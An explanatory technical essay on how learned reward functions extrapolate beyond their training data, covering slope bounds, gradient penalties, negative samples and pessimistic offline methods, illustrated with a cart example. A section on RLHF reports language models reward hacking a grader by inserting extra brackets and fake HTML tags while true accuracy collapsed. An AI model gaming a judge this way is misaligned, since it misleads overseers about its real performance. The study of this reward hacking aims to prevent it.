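The agent's choice to abstain also depends on the data including wrong answers. If the log contained only correct classifications, the average reward for every class would be +1, and an agent facing an unrecognizable image would again guess rather than abstain. Expert demonstrations resemble such a log because they contain few failures to lower the default reward prediction.

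Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the idea on reward models by training Llama 2, a pretrained language model, to give correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers a reward of 0. They trained two versions on the same balanced mix of correct and incorrect answers to questions on familiar subjects. For unfamiliar subjects, they trained one version only on correct answers and the other only on incorrect ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the first version's predicted rewards drifted toward 1 and the second's toward 0, whether or not the answer was correct. In a pretrained model, the default prediction seems to follow the labels of the unfamiliar training examples rather than the average over all labels.

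The same researchers then used reward models to train Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects. One trained on Llama 2's own answers did not, because Llama 2 tends to get unfamiliar facts wrong, so those examples had low labels. Switching from the first reward model to the second raised the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in plot summaries.

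### What a saturating output changes

Designers often pass the network's raw output through a sigmoid, which caps the reward. An unseen state can still get a reward near the top or the bottom of the range, depending on the raw output.

Suppose the cart's reward is −1 + 4 · sigmoid(z), which always lies between −1 and 3. To fit the demonstrations, z must be about 0.51 at 3 m/s and 1.10 at 4 m/s. If z continues in a straight line, it reaches 4.63 at 10 m/s, where the reward is 2.96, much less than 5 but still above every demonstrated reward. If z instead decreased at speeds above 4 m/s, the reward would fall toward −1.

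Well before the work on learned rewards, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident on inputs far from their data. Their outputs are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1, but they can stay close to 1 however far the input is from the data.

Some reward formulas, such as −log(1 − D), also remove the upper limit. If the score before the sigmoid keeps rising linearly, the reward soon does too, even though D has flattened out.

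A capped reward can fail in practice outside its training data. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model whose sigmoid score lies between 0 and 1. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing samples outside the reward model's training data, clustered in a region with scores of about 0.9. After 1,000 updates, the average score of generated samples had risen from 0.666 to 0.781, while that of real videos had barely changed, from 0.551 to 0.540. Over the same period, a standard measure of motion in the generated videos fell from 68 to 28.

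## What a slope bound does achieve

Designers adopted slope bounds for learned rewards because agents trained without them often learned badly. A slope bound also limits how steep the value function can be and how wrong the reward can be near the data.

### Agents with and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues ran the main test on six simulated robots. The simplest was a double pendulum on a cart, with 11 numbers in its state and one in its action, and the hardest was a humanoid, with 376 numbers in its state and 17 in its action. The agent had at most ten demonstrations per task, each about 1,000 steps long. The researchers kept only every twentieth step, so ten demonstrations gave about 500 expert samples.

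They used an off-policy form of adversarial imitation learning, which trains on stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. They measured success by the task's true reward, which the agent never saw:

| Discriminator training | Result |
|---|---|
| No regularization | Almost no reward |
| Spectral normalization | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalization and randomized expert labels | Much better, but far below the expert |
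| Gradient penalty | Close to the expert |
| Gradient penalty and randomized expert labels | Hardly any further gain |

The gap between agents with and without the penalty was large on every task except the double pendulum. Blondé and colleagues conclude that the penalty is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance. They limit this claim to off-policy methods and to their computing budget of 16 parallel workers for 12 or 48 hours.

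This finding is limited to off-policy methods. In the same comparison with an on-policy method, which trains only on fresh experience, agents learned well without the penalty. Three of the five robots, including the humanoid, still reached peak performance sooner with the penalty, while the other two reached it sooner without the penalty.

In their comparisons of penalty weights and sampling rules, agents whose discriminators stayed within the slope bound more consistently also received more reward. This is a correlation, and causation may run both ways, because the slope was measured at the agent's own actions and a better agent chooses different actions.

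Random expert distillation, one of the alternatives they tested, fits a reward to the expert data before policy training and then freezes it. Agents trained on this reward learned to stay upright until the time limit, but they stopped improving well below the expert's performance. Blondé and colleagues suggest that all the rewards became nearly identical once the agent behaved roughly like the expert. They did not apply a gradient penalty to this reward, so the test does not show what a slope bound does for a frozen reward.

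### A much larger comparison

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents and reached a weaker conclusion. They used five of the same simulated robots and added a five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. For the door and hammer tasks, they had demonstrations from people as well as from trained policies.

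Blondé and colleagues had mostly changed one setting at a time. Orsini and colleagues drew dozens of settings at random for each agent and compared the 95th percentile of performance under each regularizer. That percentile approximates the performance a designer could expect after trying about 13 random configurations.

Spectral normalization did best overall, and the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay tied just behind it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, and neither sets a target for the slope.

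On four of the robots, agents did very well without an explicit regularizer, whereas Blondé and colleagues had found that unregularized agents learned almost nothing on the same four. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Without a regularizer, the discriminator's best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training itself acts as a regularizer.

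Their claim that they matched this success on every task Blondé and colleagues used goes a little too far, because they did not test the double pendulum and they list the humanoid among the tasks where regularization is important.

In the journal version of their paper (2022), Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network less steep. For example, dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, so the 75% rate that worked best for hidden units in the larger study would cut it to a quarter. They thus defend the broader claim that something must keep the discriminator from becoming too steep, but give up the claim that this requires a gradient penalty.

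The large study also found that regularization helped more with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones, which is a reason to keep using it. The difference suggests that discriminators overfit more easily to quirks in human demonstrations. Most earlier work had tested only synthetic demonstrations.

Neither study tests the offline case. In both, the agents kept collecting new experience, so the penalty's good results come from a setting where fresh data can correct the direction of the reward.

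### Cliffs and ramps

Blondé and colleagues attribute the penalty's benefit to how it shapes the reward between the agent and the expert. With so few expert samples, a discriminator can learn to recognize them almost individually. The reward then has narrow peaks at those samples and is low everywhere else, so an agent that moves a little closer to the expert gets no extra reward.

For example, suppose the agent drives the cart at 1 m/s and the expert drives it at 4 m/s. Here are two discriminators that separate the samples equally well, with the reward −log(1 − D) that each one produces:

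| Speed (m/s) | D with a cliff | Reward | D with a ramp | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 3.00 |

Accelerating from 1 to 2 m/s does not change the reward with the cliff, but with the ramp it raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.43, and each further step raises it again. A slope bound of 0.3 on D rules out the cliff, so D can rise from 0.05 to 0.95 over 3 m/s only along the ramp. Blondé and colleagues compare such a ramp to an automatic curriculum that leads the agent to the expert.

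The ramp rises toward 4 m/s because the expert samples are there and carry the high label. If we swapped the labels, the same penalty would produce a ramp that fell from 1 to 4 m/s. The penalty only prevents an abrupt jump, while the labels determine whether the reward rises or falls. Above 4 m/s there are no labels to set that direction, and the penalty does not set one.

This account could also explain why off-policy agents need the penalty more. They learn values by bootstrapping, which means the estimate for one state is trained to match the next few rewards plus the estimate for a later state. A narrow peak in the reward can then become a narrow peak in the value, and the policy overfits to it. The on-policy method adds up rewards over whole runs, which dilutes a single peak. The on-policy results fit this explanation, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

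One of their side experiments, which fits less well, nudged the policy toward actions with a higher immediate reward, but only when this agreed with the direction that raised the estimated value. The two directions almost always disagreed slightly, so the nudge was rarely used and brought no improvement. If there is a ramp to the expert, the agent apparently can't follow it using only the reward for its next action.

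### From reward slope to value slope

A policy maximizes value, so a bound on the reward is more useful if it also bounds the value. Suppose the environment and the policy are deterministic and the reward has a slope of at most δ. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Suppose the current state-action pair changes by a small distance ε. The environment turns this into a change in the next state, which the policy turns into a change in the next action. Let √C be the largest factor by which one such step can multiply a small change. After k steps, the change is at most (√C)ᵏ · ε, so the reward at step k changes by at most δ · (√C)ᵏ · ε. Discounting multiplies this bound by γᵏ.

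The triangle inequality says that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The slope of Q is therefore at most

δ · (1 + γ√C + (γ√C)² + …) = δ / (1 − γ√C)

provided that γ√C is less than 1.

Blondé and colleagues give a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C). Their proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares and cites the triangle inequality, which does not justify this step. With two terms equal to 1, the square of the sum is 4, but the sum of the squares is 2. The journal version repeats the step and the bound.

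A one-dimensional example shows that the printed bound is too small. Let the next state be m · s whatever the action, let the reward be δ · s, and choose m so that γm = 0.9. The value of state s is then

δs · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10δs

The true slope is 10δ. Here √C = m, so the corrected bound is exactly 10δ, while the printed one is about 2.3δ. The gap widens as γ√C approaches 1:

| γ√C | Corrected bound | Printed bound |
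|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2δ | 1.15δ |
| 0.9 | 10δ | 2.29δ |
| 0.99 | 100δ | 7.09δ |

They make a similar slip in computing C. If the slope of the dynamics is at most A and the slope of the policy is at most B, they set C = A² · max(1, B²). The argument needs A² · (1 + B²), which is up to twice as large.

Their main qualitative point still holds after both corrections. If each step stretches differences only moderately, a reward with a bounded slope gives a value with a bounded slope. For a cart that keeps its current speed, √C is 1 and the bound becomes δ/(1 − γ), which is also the limit for two policies that hold different speeds forever.

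If γ√C is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. With γ√C = 1.1 and 100 steps, the value can be about 138,000 times as steep as the reward. Balancing robots are a plausible case, because a small tilt grows at every step. The gradient penalty limits only δ, not the stretching, which depends on the environment and the policy.

The bound also applies to the exact value under the learned reward, but an agent uses a network's estimate of that value. Smoothing the estimate directly was not enough in the experiments. All the off-policy agents, including those that failed without the penalty, used target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the actions in the value targets. Blondé and colleagues show that this acts approximately like a gradient penalty on the value estimate, but only with respect to the action. They conclude that the reward itself must be smooth.

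### How wrong the reward can be

A slope bound also limits the learned reward's error, as derived earlier. If the learned and true rewards both have slopes of at most L and agree at every demonstrated state, they differ by at most 2LD at a distance D from the data. If they have different slope limits, Lᵣ and L_R, and differ by up to e at the demonstrated states, the limit becomes e + (Lᵣ + L_R) · D.

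A slope bound on the learned reward is most useful between demonstrations, where it limits how far the reward can move from the demonstrated values. Without the bound, a network could fit the cart's rewards of 1 at 2 m/s and 1.5 at 3 m/s and still output 50 at 2.5 m/s. With L = 1, the reward at 2.5 m/s must lie between 1 and 1.5.

Just outside the data, the guarantee is still useful. If a policy never goes farther than D from the demonstrated states, the error in its value is at most 2LD/(1 − γ). For the cart with L = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

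| Speed held (m/s) | Distance from the data | Largest reward error | Largest value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 600 |

Holding 4 m/s is worth 200, so an error of 10 is tolerable. At 6 m/s the possible error is already as large as the value of the best demonstrated speed.

The guarantee limits overestimates and underestimates equally, so a designer who wants a lower bound on the true reward has to subtract the error limit from the learned reward.

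Both assumptions about the true reward can fail. Demonstrations alone don't show that the fitted rewards are correct, even at the demonstrated states. The true reward may also drop abruptly, most obviously in an accident. Suppose it drops to −1 as soon as the cart goes faster than 5 m/s and tips over. At 5.1 m/s, the straight-line reward is 2.55, so its error is 3.55. The formula allows an error of only 1.1 because it rules out such a steep drop in the true reward.

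### Gradient regularization and reward hacking

Some recent evidence comes from language models, where a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduced it with a penalty that sounds like the one in imitation learning but acts on something else. They train the policy to maximize

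J(φ) − λ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ is the policy's weights, J(φ) is its average learned reward, and the gradient is with respect to φ. The penalty favors policies whose average reward barely changes when their weights change slightly. It does not alter the reward function or limit how steeply the reward varies with its input.

Ackermann and colleagues' argument for it uses a slope bound on the true reward, not the learned one. If the true reward has a slope of at most L, two replies at distance d can differ in true reward by at most L · d. If their learned rewards differ by more than that, the learned reward must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak of the learned reward is likely to produce such pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions with bell-shaped noise. They acknowledge that the result does not carry over directly to text, where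 distance is hard to define.

In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. In another set, the models solved school math problems, and a small language model graded the answers during training. That judge could see the correct solution but was still easy to fool. The table gives win rates for instructions and true accuracy for math, in percent:

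| Training | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The drop from 37.5% to 1.9% is an example of reward hacking. In the smaller model's run, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Unregularized models got undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The policy gradient grew as the hacking began.

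Gradient regularization did best in every column. Its comparison with the drift penalty is less reliable for the math tasks than for the instruction tasks, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty's strength for math. The gains were smaller when a simple rule checked the answers instead of a judge. The 1.5B model reached 75.7% with gradient regularization and 72.9% without any.

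These experiments are closer to the offline problem than the imitation studies are, in that the reward model is fitted once, to replies from the initial policy, and the search then moves to replies outside the model's training data. On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues checked the reward model against a larger model that supplied the correct preferences. The reward model's error on the current policy's replies fell as the policy gradient shrank, and with strong regularization it fell below its starting level. Avoiding sharp peaks thus seems to steer the search toward replies that the reward model scores accurately.

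However, the reward for any unseen reply stays the same, and a wrong reward need not have a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor regions where the learned reward is flat but incorrect, though they did not see this happen. The cart's straight-line reward could produce this problem. Once the policy holds the throttle fully open, small changes in the policy's weights no longer change the cart's speed. The policy gradient and the penalty are then both close to zero, even though the cart is already on its side.

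## What makes a reward fall outside the data

A learned reward decreases outside its training data only if something in the method lowers it there. The simplest way is to penalize distance from the demonstrations.

### Subtracting a penalty for distance

A designer who knows a slope bound L for the true reward can use it to calculate a lower limit on that reward. The designer can replace the learned reward with the lower envelope, which is the lowest reward that fits the data and obeys the bound. If L = 1 and the nearest demonstrated state has a reward of 2 and is 6 m/s away, the envelope at 10 m/s is 2 − 1 × 6 = −4. The designer could instead keep the learned reward and subtract its largest possible error, which is 2L times the distance D to the nearest demonstrated state. The straight-line reward at 10 m/s is 5, so this gives 5 − 2 × 1 × 6 = −7.

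The lower envelope is the better of these two bounds. It fits the data and keeps its slope within L, so the true reward could equal it, and no higher lower bound is valid. The other reward falls by 1.5 per m/s above 4 m/s, which breaks the designer's original slope bound of 1.

A smaller penalty is enough to rank every unseen state below its nearest demonstrated state. The learned reward of an unseen state can exceed that of its nearest demonstrated state by at most L · D, where D is the distance between them, so subtracting more than L · D ranks the unseen state lower. With L = 1 and a reward of 2 at 4 m/s, the reward at 10 m/s can be at most 8. A penalty of 1.1 per m/s of distance reduces that to 1.4, which is below 2. Without the slope bound, the reward might rise faster than any fixed penalty rate.

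The lower limits can fail if the true reward breaks the slope bound, as it does when it drops to −1 just above 5 m/s because the cart tips over. With L = 1 and a true reward that follows the straight line up to that speed:

| Speed (m/s) | True reward | Straight-line reward | Lower envelope | Straight line minus 2L · D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5.1 | −1 | 2.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
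| 6 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | 5 | −4 | −7 |

At 5.1 m/s, both penalized rewards are above the true reward. The lower envelope does not fall to −1 until 7 m/s. So the guarantee fails just past the tipping point, at the first dangerous speeds an accelerating cart would reach. A larger L helps only if the designer knows how sudden the drop is. If the cart tipped at 4.01 m/s, L would have to be at least 300.

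The ranking still holds because it depends only on the learned reward. In both penalized columns, every speed above 4 m/s scores below 2, so the policy gains nothing by holding a faster speed, even though the reward understates how bad tipping over is.

A penalty can use a learned measure of novelty instead of a distance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A second network learns to predict the output of the reward model's early layers on typical answers. Its error is small for similar answers and larger for unusual ones. The method subtracts this error, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward.

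### Negative samples near the demonstrations

Another approach is to train the network itself to output low numbers at chosen unfamiliar inputs, called negative samples. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) writes out a general form of the extra loss, though its experiments do not use it:

(average reward on unfamiliar pairs) − (average reward on recorded pairs)

Minimizing the first term lowers the reward on the unfamiliar state-action pairs. The second term stops the network from lowering the reward everywhere.

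This is the Wasserstein critic's objective with a different choice of bad samples, and one extra bad sample can change which critic is best. Suppose the expert drives at 4 m/s, a poor driver drives at 2 m/s, and the slope bound is 1. A critic can score the expert 2 points above the poor driver whether its score rises, stays flat or falls above 4 m/s. If we add 10 m/s as a second bad sample, the expert's score minus the average bad score is −2 for the rising critic, 1 for the flat one and 4 for the falling one. The added sample therefore makes the reward fall above 4 m/s, while the slope bound keeps the difference finite.

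Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, combined negative samples with a distance penalty. Their algorithm, VINS, applies them to values instead of rewards. The reward in their tasks is already known: a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. They reason that an unseen state next to a demonstrated one should have a lower value, because the expert would otherwise probably have visited it. Their rule for an unseen state s is

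V(s) = V(nearest demonstrated state) − λ · (distance to that state)

The robot starts from the action that a copy of the expert's policy would take and generates random variations of it. It predicts the next state for each variation with a learned dynamics model and picks the variation whose predicted state has the highest value. Since values fall with distance from the demonstrations, this choice tends to bring the robot back to them.

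Luo, Xu and Ma prove that the robot then stays close to the demonstrated states. Their theorem assumes that the value functions, the dynamics and the copied policy are all Lipschitz, and it assumes the rule above separately. That separate assumption would be unnecessary if a Lipschitz bound made values decrease with distance from the data. The theorem also requires that λ exceed a threshold that grows with the value function's Lipschitz constant, and that some action always lead back toward the demonstrations. Luo, Xu and Ma give a robot that has fallen off a cliff as a case their method cannot handle, and a cart on its side is another.

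VINS can't enforce the rule at every unseen state, so it adds random noise to demonstrated states. It trains the value at each noisy state to equal the value at the original state minus λ times the size of the noise. This assumes that the original state is the nearest demonstrated one. The assumption is reasonable when the demonstrations form a thin surface in a space with many dimensions, because random noise is then nearly perpendicular to the surface. The assumption fails for the cart, whose state has one dimension. Adding 1 m/s to 2 m/s gives 3 m/s, which is also a demonstrated speed and has a higher reward.

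The main tests used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up or push an object. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten training runs:

| Method | Pick, 100 demonstrations | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
| VINS | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| VINS without negative samples | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
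| VINS without starting from copied actions | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |

On Pick with 100 demonstrations, removing the negative samples cut the success rate from 75.7% to 48.5%. Copying alone reached 66.8%, so a learned value with nothing to lower it outside the data was worse than no learned value. But the negative samples were not enough by themselves, since the success rate fell to 28.5% when the search was free to move away from the copied actions. Luo, Xu and Ma suspect that the dynamics model was inaccurate there. Replacing it with the true dynamics raised the success rate to 51.4%.

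The paper did not test an explicit gradient penalty. It states that neural networks satisfy its Lipschitz assumption, so the version without negative samples had some finite slope bound and still performed badly. But the experiments did not control the size of that bound.

### From values to learned rewards

Azad and colleagues apply the idea to rewards learned offline. Their network predicts a vector that summarizes the features an expert is likely to encounter after a given state and action. The reward is the length of this vector, which is larger for what the expert does often. They add noise to recorded states and actions, and train the reward of each noisy pair to equal

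(reward of the original pair) · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two pairs, measured in learned features, and σ controls the rate of decay. With σ = 0.3, a noisy pair keeps 33% of the reward at a distance of 0.1 and 4% at a distance of 0.3.

Multiplying by this factor lowers the reward only because the reward is a vector's length, which cannot be negative. A reward of −2 would rise toward zero, as it does in PURPLE. The decaying reward also levels off at zero, whereas the penalty in VINS keeps growing. If the cart's reward decayed in this way from 2 at 4 m/s, with σ = 1, it would be 0.74 at 5 m/s and 0.005 at 10 m/s. Tipping over would still score slightly higher than standing still, which has a reward of 0. A linear penalty with λ = 1 would lower the reward to −4 at 10 m/s.

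Azad and colleagues tested learned rewards on corrupted recordings, with and without negative samples in training. The total reward fell only modestly with increasing noise when training had no negative samples, but with them it dropped even at the lowest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.1, and then fell much more steeply. This is direct evidence that negative samples make the reward fall outside the data. But the test is favorable because it uses the same kind of random noise that produced the negative samples. In the robot-hand tasks, the training noise also had a standard deviation of 0.1. Policy search is a harder case because it looks for high-reward states, which random noise rarely produces.

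The policies improved most on three tasks from ManiSkill2, a set of simulated robot manipulation problems whose recordings contain no rewards. Azad and colleagues trained policies on their reward with two offline algorithms, f-DVL and SparseQL. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Task | Copying the expert's actions | Learned reward with f-DVL | Learned reward with SparseQL |
|---|---|---|---|
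| Picking up a cube | 91.8 | 88.8 | 96.7 |
| Stacking cubes | 51.4 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Turning a faucet | 20.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 |

Negative samples gave similar or better results on all three tasks and helped more on the harder ones. The exponential decay outperformed the linear penalty from VINS, especially for stacking cubes. The method did about as well as copying on eight other simulated tasks.

These scores depend partly on access to the simulator. For each training run, Azad and colleagues kept the version of the policy that did best in regular trial runs, which someone with only recordings could not do. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points for stacking cubes with SparseQL.

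Azad and colleagues warn that their negative samples prevent overestimates only near the demonstrations, and that the reward may still be too high farther away. They tested this by letting an agent explore a simulated running task with a reward trained beforehand on demonstrations, and it did notably worse than an agent trained on the true reward. The cart would have the same problem. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a sample starting from 4 m/s would exceed 6 m/s only about once in 30,000 draws, so training would almost never directly lower the reward at 10 m/s.

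A slope bound extends the protection slightly. Suppose negative samples make the cart's reward fall at a rate of λ between 4 and 5 m/s. Above 5 m/s, the reward can rise again at a rate of up to L. The bound also limits falls, so λ cannot exceed L, and the reward may be back at 2 by 6 m/s. The bound therefore at most doubles the protected distance for the cart. It can also weaken the effect of the negative samples. With L = 0.5, a reward that fits the data cannot be lower than 1.5 at 5 m/s, however strongly the training loss pushes it down.

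### Lowering the reward where the policy goes

Negative samples made with random noise cover only the area around the demonstrations, and a policy may leave that area. The policy's own states and actions can serve as negative samples instead. The online adversarial imitation methods that Orsini and colleagues tested use them automatically. Luo, Xu and Ma drop their artificial negative samples when the agent can interact with the environment, because the agent then collects bad runs anyway.

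Offline, CLARE replaces these new experiences with simulated runs in a learned dynamics model. Yue and colleagues alternate between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward to minimize

(average on simulated runs) − (average on expert data) − (weighted average on all recorded data) + (penalty on large rewards)

All three averages are of the learned reward. The recorded data can include runs by less skilled drivers or robots as well as the expert's. The last term penalizes the square of the reward, which stops the reward gap between simulated and recorded data from growing without limit. A Wasserstein critic limits this gap by bounding the slope instead.

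The weights depend on how uncertain the dynamics model is about each recorded pair. An expert pair with uncertainty above a threshold u gets a negative weight that exactly cancels its contribution to the expert average. CLARE spreads the canceled amount evenly over all recorded pairs below the threshold, including those from less skilled behavior. It can therefore exclude an expert's action from the expert average if the model can't predict the result well.

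Yue and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's return can fall short of the expert's. The bound multiplies the average model error along the policy's path by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when γ = 0.99, but multiplies the difference between the policy's behavior and the expert data by only 2. Avoiding poorly modeled states can therefore be worth some departure from the expert.

CLARE scored between 2,605 and 4,991 in the test where an unprotected reward led to scores between roughly 0 and 48. It beat copying on all four tasks, but on one it scored less than half as high as the expert data. Performance improved as Yue and colleagues lowered u, which makes the method more conservative, although the effect of u differed between tasks. CLARE also penalizes the policy for departing from recorded actions, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

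Yue and colleagues then used the learned reward to train an agent in the real simulator. The agent learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward. Simulated runs may lower the reward over a wider area than noise does, which could explain why this result differs from the drop that Azad and colleagues saw, but the two tests used different methods and training data.

The dynamics model has the same gaps as the data, which limits the accuracy of the simulated runs. If a model trained on speeds up to 4 m/s predicts that the cart cannot go faster, no simulated run reaches 10 m/s and the reward there stays high. Since the model predicts no harm from holding the throttle fully open, the policy may learn to do so and tip the real cart over.

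BiCQL-ML takes a less direct route. Park first trains values with conservative Q-learning, which lowers them for unseen actions in recorded states. The method then fits the reward to

Q(s, a) − γ · log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′))

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. It does this fit only at recorded transitions, so the reward at an unseen state still depends on how the reward network extrapolates. The convergence proof assumes that the reward is Lipschitz in the network's weights, which is not a limit on how fast the reward changes between states.

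With a single demonstration, BiCQL-ML did best on three of four simulated walking and running tasks. Park trained the policies for these tests in the simulator after fixing the reward, but did not test what happens without the conservative step. Kang describes another method that similarly penalizes values while learning a reward. Its guarantee on the reward error assumes a linear form for the environment and does not extend directly to neural networks.

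### Building in a default

A designer can also decide in advance what the reward should be in an unfamiliar state. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, first train a policy q to copy the expert and then define the reward as

r(s, a) = α · log(q(a|s) / p(a|s))

Here p is a default policy, usually one that chooses all actions with equal probability, and α is a positive constant. The policy q is meant to match the expert where there are data and return to p elsewhere. If it does, the two probabilities are equal in an unfamiliar state, and the reward is zero because log 1 = 0.

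With four possible actions and α = 1, the rewards might be:

| Situation | Probability under q | Probability under p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's action in a demonstrated state | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.36 |
| Any other action in that state | 0.01 | 0.25 | −3.22 |
| Any action in an unfamiliar state | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, repeating the expert's action forever earns a total discounted reward of about 136, while staying in unfamiliar states earns 0. This encourages the policy to return to the demonstrated states. But an unfamiliar state scores higher than a mistake in a familiar one, so a robot that can no longer perform the expert's action, perhaps because a motor has weakened, would earn more reward by leaving the demonstrated states.

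Ordinary networks do not return to the default outside the data. Watson and colleagues found that their copied policies typically chose the most extreme actions available there. If q gave such an action a probability of 0.97, the action's reward would be 1.36, the same as for the expert's action in a demonstrated state. Watson and colleagues fix this with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which makes the policy approximately return to p away from the data. They can also keep adjusting the reward on new data during policy training to stop a policy from exploiting the remaining errors.

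Watson and colleagues tested the method offline on four simulated walking and running tasks, with extra recordings from another agent's training. Neither it nor the alternatives solved the tasks with only a few demonstrations. With more, it did reasonably well, which they attribute partly to the quality of the copied policy. When the recordings came from people controlling a robot arm, offline training brought some improvement on the simpler tasks but little overall.

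### What pessimism costs

All these methods lower the reward of unfamiliar states, whether or not those states are bad. The cart stays upright at 5 m/s. If the true reward there is 2.5, holding that speed is worth 250, compared with 200 for holding 4 m/s. A distance penalty with λ = 1 gives 5 m/s a reward of 1, so the policy stays at 4 m/s and earns 50 less than it could. Nothing in the recordings shows that 5 m/s is safe but 5.1 m/s is not.

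Recovery moves are a more awkward case, because careful experts seldom need them. An action that brings a robot back to the demonstrations may be one the expert never had to take, so Luo, Xu and Ma penalize unseen states but not unseen actions.

Whether the penalty applies to the reward or to the value can change what the policy does. Suppose a gust pushes the cart to 5 m/s, and holding that speed earns 1 per step, for a value of 100. No demonstration shows braking at 5 m/s, so suppose the learned reward for it is −4. Braking for one step and then holding 4 m/s is worth −4 + 0.99 × 200 = 194, which is more than 100, so the policy brakes. If the reward for braking were 1, its value would be 199, and a penalty of more than 99 applied directly to that value would make the policy stay at 5 m/s. Offline reinforcement learning uses penalties this large.

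*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents PessORL, a method that lowers values at unseen states as well as for unseen actions. PessORL trains several dynamics models and treats a state as unfamiliar where their predictions disagree. Li and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty puts the average value at unfamiliar states below the average at recorded ones. They also note that, with finite data, they cannot bound the error of the values outside the data.

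Li and colleagues tested eight datasets that contained expert runs of walking and running robots. Copying the recorded actions beat PessORL on four of them. On one, copying scored 94, conservative Q-learning 80 and PessORL 71. Li and colleagues attribute such results to overly low value estimates. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the scores of both conservative methods on that dataset varied by 15 to 20 points between runs. PessORL did better than copying on all four datasets from a half-trained policy, where there was more room to improve on the recorded behavior.

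The amount of noise is also hard to choose. In Azad and colleagues' tests on stacking cubes, too much noise hurt performance. Too slow a decay also hurt it, because noisy and expert pairs then received similar rewards. They warn that a very fast decay would suppress useful actions that are slightly unusual. They suggest noise about as large as the typical variation in the demonstrations and a σ between three and seven times the noise level, although σ was ten times the noise level in their ManiSkill2 experiments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) trains values on noisy actions with a penalty, which lowers values away from the recorded actions. It also reports that the best noise level is hard to find without knowledge of the dataset. An offline learner cannot try several levels in the environment.

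### Slope bounds and negative samples in the same experiment

The clearest test would train an offline reward four times: with a gradient penalty, with negative samples, with both, and with neither. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest studies differ in what they learn and in what they vary:

| Study | What it learns | Varies the smoothness? | Varies the push downward outside the data? |
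|---|---|---|---|
| Blondé and colleagues | Online reward | yes | no, always present |
| Luo, Xu and Ma | Offline value | no | yes |
| Azad and colleagues | Offline reward | no | yes |

Two other offline studies come close. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) trains a discriminator to separate expert data from a larger mixed set, and varies the strength of its gradient penalty. The penalty was crucial for good performance. But the mixed data always served as negative samples, and the discriminator's output set the weight given to each recorded action during imitation, so no policy searched for states where that output was high.

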